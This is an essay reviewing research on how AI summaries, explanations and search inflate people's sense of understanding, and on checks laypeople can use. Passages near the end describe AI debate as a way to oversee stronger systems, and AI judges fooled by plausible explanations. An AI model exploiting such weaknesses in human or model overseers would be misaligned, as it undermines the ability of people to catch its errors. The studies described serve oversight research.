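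Random assignment should have made the groups equally knowledgeable on average, so at least one group misjudged itself. The ratings alone don't show which one, because participants did not have to answer the new questions. The group without the internet may have underrated itself, since Meyers and colleagues found that struggling to explain one thing lowers people's confidence about other things. This is less likely for the people who read the same explanations as the searchers, because they had no such struggle.

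Later results mostly support the effect. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated it in four experiments, again comparing people who searched for explanations with people who only read them. Lew and Flanagin (2024) describe related studies in which people who had searched the web also rated their memory and intelligence higher. But a conference poster by Bittner and Storm (2021), *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, reported no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge, though this doesn't show that the effect is absent.

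Someone who uses a search engine has to choose a page, find the relevant passage and decide whether it answers the question. A chatbot removes some of this work. It might therefore inflate people's feeling of knowledge less than a search engine does if that feeling comes from doing the work, but more if it comes from having an answer available.

### Learning from a summary or from links

Melumad and Yun (2025) compared learning from large language models with learning from web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*). They proposed that people who read a model's summary learn less deeply because they don't have to find and combine the sources themselves.

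*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, learned about the subject from either ChatGPT or Google, and then wrote their advice. The people who used ChatGPT might have received different facts from those who used Google, so in the second experiment 1,979 people typed a single query and got the same information whatever they typed. Some saw it as linked websites and others as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries, so that the brand was the same for everyone.

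People who learned from summaries spent less time learning, put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more similar from person to person, and other people were less likely to adopt it. The differences remained when the summaries came with live web links.

These results are evidence of shallower learning, but weak evidence that people overrate what they have learned. Melumad wrote in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that asking a language model "feels like effortless learning". Yet the participants who read summaries also reported learning fewer new things. Their sense of having learned fell along with their effort, as one would expect if they judged themselves fairly well. They may still have overrated their learning, but only comparing their reports with test scores could show that.

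The quality of the advice is also hard to judge from these measures. Longer and more varied advice may reflect deeper knowledge, or it may include odd suggestions from a poor website. Four correct sentences may help a friend grow tomatoes more than ten original ones would. Participants also received the same payment however good their advice was, so those with a summary had little reason to go beyond it.

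Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, came closer to measuring depth. They had university students research a scientific question with either a language model or a search engine and then make a recommendation. The students who used the language model reported less mental effort but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. However, the study still measured the quality of students' writing, and students who put little effort into the research may have put little into the writing too.

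### Predicting what a model will answer

An explanation from an AI system can also make people overrate how well they understand the system. A person who has read a chatbot's reasons for one answer may feel that they know how it will answer the next question. Researchers can test this by showing people a question and the model's answer, changing the question slightly, and asking them to predict the new answer. If people predict better after reading the model's explanation of its first answer, researchers say the explanation has counterfactual simulatability. Ylikoski similarly describes understanding as the ability to say what would happen under different conditions.

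Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The yes-or-no questions needed some background knowledge, such as whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. A changed version of that question added the condition that the sea was 4,000 metres higher. Participants had to predict GPT-4's answer, even if they thought it would be wrong, first without the model's explanation and later with it.

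Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent. The table shows accuracy for each kind of changed question.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "all" became "some" | 82% | 84% |
| It included extra facts | 76% | 82% |
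| A related term replaced the key term | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a new question | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new question | 46% | 47% |
| It reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |

People did best when the question had barely changed, because they could predict that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. They improved most clearly when the explanation included a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a plausible detail misled them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

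Hong and Roth overstate the result for people when they write that explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and language models. Each row of the table represents 100 questions, so the overall gain for people is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A rough 95 percent interval calculated from these counts runs from a loss of three percentage points to a gain of seven. The calculation does not account for the same people answering many questions, and answering them twice.

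The rise in confidence is much larger, and is unlikely to be due to chance. But the explanations always came in the second round, and no group repeated its predictions without them, so some of the confidence may have come from practice, or from assuming that more information must help. Because a rating of 4.38 isn't a probability, we can't calculate exactly how overconfident people were, but their confidence was close to the top of the scale while they got more than a third of the predictions wrong. The study is reasonable evidence that explanations can raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. It is weak evidence of how common this is, since it used one older model, short factual questions and students with an interest in AI.

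Two other language models also made predictions, and their scores improved far more than the students' did. Unlike the students, the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error. In one comparison, GPT-4's explanations raised the weaker model's score from 47.6 to 80.7 percent. The share of questions it guessed on rose from 56.6 to 91.4 percent, while the accuracy of those guesses rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 percent. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from guessing more often, which helped because its guesses were usually right. The students also became more confident, but their predictions were much less accurate.

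### Could scientists have the same illusion?

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They looked at how scientists hope to use AI, such as to summarise the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data too complex for people and review papers. Each use appeals to scientists because AI seems to overcome a human limit, such as lack of time or objectivity. This makes them inclined to trust AI, and so to mistake what it can do for what they understand themselves.

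Messeri and Crockett described three ways AI could lead scientists to overrate their understanding. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a model predicts it well. They may believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can help test. Or they may think a tool is objective, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

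This argument is about what could happen, and it extends findings about laypeople to working scientists. One can object that scientists have always relied on instruments and colleagues they don't fully understand, and that science has advanced because of it. A biologist doesn't need to know how a statistics program inverts a matrix. The reply is that such a program does a narrow job that other people have checked, while a language model may also interpret the results. If many laboratories rely on the same few models, they may also make the same mistakes, in which case the laboratories' agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

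Later evidence mainly concerns the claim about narrowing, and it is mixed. In a 2026 *Nature* study of about 41 million research papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about five percent smaller. Most of the AI-assisted papers used older kinds of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues studied language models and found that scientists who adopted them cited more varied work than before, including more books and lesser-known papers. Neither team asked scientists how well they understood their own findings, so these studies don't test the central claim about an illusion of understanding.

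### When students take a test

Unlike many of the studies above, experiments in education test knowledge, and on average students score higher with AI. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined the results of randomised trials on students in fields such as medicine. In 12 trials with 955 students, those who used language models as personal learning aids scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of theoretical knowledge (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). That would put the average student with such an aid ahead of about 70 percent of the students without one.

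The reviewers rated the certainty of this result as very low because the trials disagreed so much. They estimated that the effect in a new setting could lie anywhere between −0.81 and 1.88 standard deviations, from serious harm to a very large benefit. *Learning aid* is also a broad category, and a program that asks a student questions could have the opposite effect from one that gives answers.

*The calculator analogy* summarises four large meta-analyses from 2025 that also found generally positive effects on achievement. In one, the benefits were largest for knowledge and skills, and smaller and more fragile for students' ability to work independently. A student who does well with a model may not know how well they would do without it.

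Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. A third group had only their books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the third group, and those with the tutoring version scored 127 percent higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the third group, and the tutoring group scored about the same as the third group.

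The students' impressions did not match their results. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam than they had. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* reports a similar mismatch among undergraduates. Those who used ChatGPT said they were more mentally engaged, but they did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

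Melumad and Yun's participants, by contrast, reported learning less when they had learned from a summary. The two groups may have differed because they had different evidence of how much they had learned. People who spend a few minutes reading a summary can tell that they did little work. The students in Turkey had just solved a page of maths problems. Getting problems right is usually a good sign that a student has learned how to do them, but it was a poor sign here because the chatbot had supplied many of the answers.

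## Which checks still work for someone who lacks the expertise?

The students in Turkey could have found out how little they had learned by trying one problem without the chatbot. That check works because it doesn't depend on how much they felt they had learned. Someone judging an explanation likewise needs checks that don't depend on how satisfying it is.

A check is more useful if a wrong explanation can't easily pass it, and if the reader needs little knowledge to use it. The table lists some checks in rough order, starting with those a wrong explanation can pass most easily.

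| Check | What the reader needs | How a wrong explanation can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does it add anything to the question? | The question itself | It includes any new claim |
| Does it contradict itself? | Careful reading, sometimes arithmetic | Its errors are consistent |
| Can the writer answer follow-up questions? | Good questions | The writer has a fluent reply |
| Does it survive an opponent's arguments? | The ability to follow both sides | Its defender argues better |
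| Do independent sources agree? | Some idea of which sources are independent | The mistake is a common one |
| Has this source been right before? | A record of answers that came true | A good source makes a rare error |
| Does it predict something that a rival explanation does not? | A way to observe the result | The prediction comes true for another reason |

### Three checks on one wrong explanation

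Suppose a website says that bread goes stale because its water slowly evaporates through the crust, so the inside dries out and hardens. Unlike "bread goes stale because it loses its freshness", this explanation does more than restate the question, and it doesn't contradict itself. A reader who checked only those two things would accept it.

The third check is whether the explanation implies something the reader can observe. If evaporation is the cause, a loaf in a sealed bag should stay soft, but it goes firm within days despite losing hardly any water. The main reason is that starch, which takes up water and softens in the oven, gradually crystallises again as the bread sits. An unwrapped loaf also dries out, so the website has mistaken a contributing cause for the main one.

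A useful prediction is likely to come true if the explanation is right and unlikely to if it is wrong, which gives it a high likelihood ratio. An unwrapped loaf will get lighter and harder whichever explanation is right, so weighing one doesn't help a reader choose between them. Finding a useful prediction can take some knowledge of the rival explanations. And for many explanations, such as the one about DNA repair in bladder cells, a layperson can't observe the result.

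### Asking questions

If a chatbot says that bread goes stale because water evaporates from it, a reader could instead ask why warming a stale loaf softens it, since heat should dry the bread further. The chatbot might reply that heat drives moisture from the crust back into the middle, which sounds reasonable and may leave the reader less suspicious than before. Follow-up questions are an easier test for a language model than for a person who is bluffing, because the model can produce a fluent reply to almost anything.

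In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024 to answer factual and maths questions. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. The participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They kept their final answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they corrected an error, and in two of those ChatGPT had changed its own answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

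This was a small study, and other results are more mixed. In earlier studies cited by *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), longer exchanges sometimes helped people rely on an AI system more appropriately than a fixed explanation did, but sometimes led them to rely on it when it was wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when the system asked them questions that made them reason about its answer. This requires effort from the reader, as answering a question did in the experiments on jargon.

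Restating an explanation in one's own words also requires effort from the reader, but the evaporation account and the air-bubble story about ice are both easy to restate. Predicting a new case is a better test if the reader writes down the prediction before asking the chatbot, then checks it by looking at the bread.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with the help of an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real web pages, both, or neither. The *d′* values and the share of correct answers in the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

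| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions answered correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

People shown only an answer did worse than chance, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers were more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, nearly cancelling the benefit.

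Most of the 308 people (189) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links and ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate. The links may be worse in ordinary use, since other researchers have found AI search engines citing pages that don't support their answers.

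Explanations also discouraged people from asking more. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3 percent of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6 percent when it added one.

In the experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A contradiction was therefore a very good sign of error in this set, but someone who checked only for contradictions would have missed the other nine wrong answers.

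Readers also missed or ignored many of the contradictions. They accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so part of this difference may come from the three questions where they occurred.

### Hearing the other side

A reader who can't find the flaw in an explanation may recognise it when someone else points it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. This goes further than the two-sided explanations tested on exam problems, because each side can answer the other.

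Debate had mixed results in the 2024 experiments described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It helped judges in experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues, where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting a model judge answer alone.

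Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited evidence. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was right about half the time. Judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

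Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two opposing advisers, and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with one. The single adviser moved people towards its position by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. According to the session counts, agreement with it rose from 62 to 84 percent when it was right, and from 39 to 63 percent when it was wrong.

Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, counted as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 percent.

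The newest results also support this, but less firmly than their summary suggests. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single AI advocate, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among those who read a debate and fell from 51.2 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned one advocate.

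The debate group had started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to chance. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people. At those sizes, by a rough calculation, neither the gap between their final scores nor the debate group's lead over guessing is statistically significant. Two other groups read debates on their question before discussing it. Combining all three groups gives scores of about 48 percent before the debate and 59 percent after, which is a fairer estimate of the benefit. Discussing the question afterwards added little or nothing.

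After a debate, people's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. In the groups Carro and colleagues analysed, people who were at least 75 percent sure were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone. But the researchers wrote the statements, no specialist verified them, and the debaters defended assigned positions. In ordinary life, a reader usually has to look for the other side.

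### Five ways to choose between experts

When two experts disagree, a layperson can try to settle the question or judge the experts. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that relying on an expert had to be blind, since the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson may still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He listed five sources of evidence for such a judgment.

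A novice comparing two experts' arguments usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, and Goldman thought this was some evidence of greater knowledge. He was warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. Language models weaken both signs, since they can answer objections smoothly on either side of a question.

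Another source is agreement from other experts. The number who agree matters less than how they came to agree. If *H* is the claim, and *X* and *Y* stand for two experts believing it, their joint belief changes the odds of *H* by

*P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]*.

Suppose each expert accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and the novice starts at 50 percent. The first expert's agreement raises the novice's belief to 80 percent. If the second expert's judgment is independent of the first's, given whether the claim is true, the second's agreement raises it to about 94 percent. But if the second is a follower who believes whatever the first believes, the follower would agree whether the claim was true or false, so the novice's belief stays at 80 percent, no matter how many such followers agree. The same is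 true of a follower who agrees with the first expert only some of the time, as long as agreement is equally likely for true and false claims.

Novices can seldom measure this independence. Scientists who criticise one another's work are probably independent to some degree. Three websites that copied the same press release are not independent at all, and three chatbots trained on much the same text may be less independent than they seem.

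Credentials and ratings are also evidence of someone's competence, since they reflect what other experts think of it. They fail when the whole profession is mistaken about what it knows. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

An expert's conflicts of interest are often the easiest evidence for a novice to find. Goldman describes a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. This difference doesn't show which reports were wrong, because companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. The check also fails when experts on both sides have something to gain, or when a whole field exaggerates its findings to attract money.

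Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence a novice has. A novice can later check some claims without the knowledge needed to make them. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A car owner who can't judge a mechanic's diagnosis can tell whether the car starts after the repair. With so many possible repairs, a mechanic who keeps choosing ones that work is unlikely to be guessing. People with proven expertise can then vouch for others, including those they train.

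Track records can be hard to get. Jurors can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, and a patient who recovers may not know whether the treatment helped. An AI system's record may apply only to one version and one kind of question. Still, track records seem to become more useful when writing becomes a poorer guide to quality. On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on workers' reputation scores after cover letters became less informative.

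*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, but doubts that Goldman's alternative will reliably make their judgments better justified. Goldman himself called the outlook mixed. His criteria help most when they all favour the same expert, and he gave no formula for cases where the better-qualified expert also has the larger financial interest.

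### Leaving the page

Professional fact checkers use several of these criteria at once by looking for what others say about a source. In 2019, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew reported watching ten fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact checkers scanned the page briefly, then opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site, a practice Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading. They reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

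Lateral reading, or checking what other sites say about a source, takes little knowledge of the subject, and someone who publishes a misleading page can't easily control what those sites say. In 2022, Folco Panizza and colleagues tested it in two online experiments with 5,387 people, who judged whether social media posts about science were valid. A pop-up recommending fact checkers' techniques led more people to use them and improved accuracy when the source was unfamiliar. Paying people for correct judgments improved accuracy overall, so part of the problem may be that people don't think checking is worth the effort.

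Searching online to evaluate a false news article can also make people more likely to believe it, as Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in five experiments reported in 2024. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. Someone who searches for the claim itself may find only other pages that repeat it, whereas lateral reading starts with who is making the claim. A chatbot's answer may have no author to look up, so the reader has to find an independent source for its claims.

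### Can another model do the judging?

A reader without expertise might ask a second AI system whether the first one is right. The second system may know more than the reader, but plausible explanations can sway it too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images such as medical scans and charts. The models saw the same image and answer with or without an explanation.

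| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

Explanations made the models accept more right and wrong answers alike, with no clear change on average in their ability to tell the two apart. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification, much as in Marusich and colleagues' experiment with people. The overall share of correct judgments fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would hardly notice that the models had become worse at catching errors.

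The models' judgments were slightly stricter when the explanation was generic text that said nothing about the question, and much stricter when it belonged to another question. Children, by contrast, often gave a restatement a middling grade. The models did not detect explanations that supported the wrong answer but were about the right image.

Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not for every model. Hiding the explanation from the second model would make it reject more answers, but Cai and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that it would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is worth doing mainly when accepting a wrong answer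 would do more harm than rejecting a right one.

The second model is more useful when it can already answer the question correctly. On Carro and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.8 percent of the time before reading any debate and 90.4 percent after. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 percent to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A layperson would have done better to rely on either model than to read the debate and decide alone. But this advantage depends on what the models learned in training. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13.1 percent before the debate and 8.1 percent after.

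Asking several copies of the same model adds little protection. In panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they abandoned correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent after discussion. The researchers had also given those judges different demographic profiles, so the improvement may not come from mixing models alone.

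### Can people learn to judge better?

In most trials of training, researchers have taught people to judge claims and sources rather than explanations. One of the largest, which Allen Nsangi and colleagues published in 2017, took place in 120 primary schools in Uganda. Children in half the schools had lessons on judging claims about medical treatments. They learned, for example, that if someone recovers after taking a remedy, that doesn't show the remedy worked, because the person might have recovered anyway.

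On a multiple-choice test, 69 percent of the children who had the lessons reached the passing score, compared with 27 percent of the others. A year later the figures were 80 and 52 percent. The test covered the same principles as the lessons, so the results show that children can learn such principles and apply them to written examples, but not how they would respond to a persuasive relative or a chatbot.

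Lateral reading can also be taught in ordinary classes. In 2022, Wineburg and colleagues reported a trial with 499 American high school students, some of whom had six 50-minute lessons on it. Those students improved more at judging the credibility of online material than students in regular classes did. Whole classes received the lessons, so other differences between the classes may have affected the result.

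Other training has mainly made people more suspicious. In the online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation, so that they will recognise the techniques later. Early studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five of these studies in 2023, measuring players' ability to distinguish true from fake news separately from their general tendency to call news false. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, but did make them more likely to call any item false, including the true ones.
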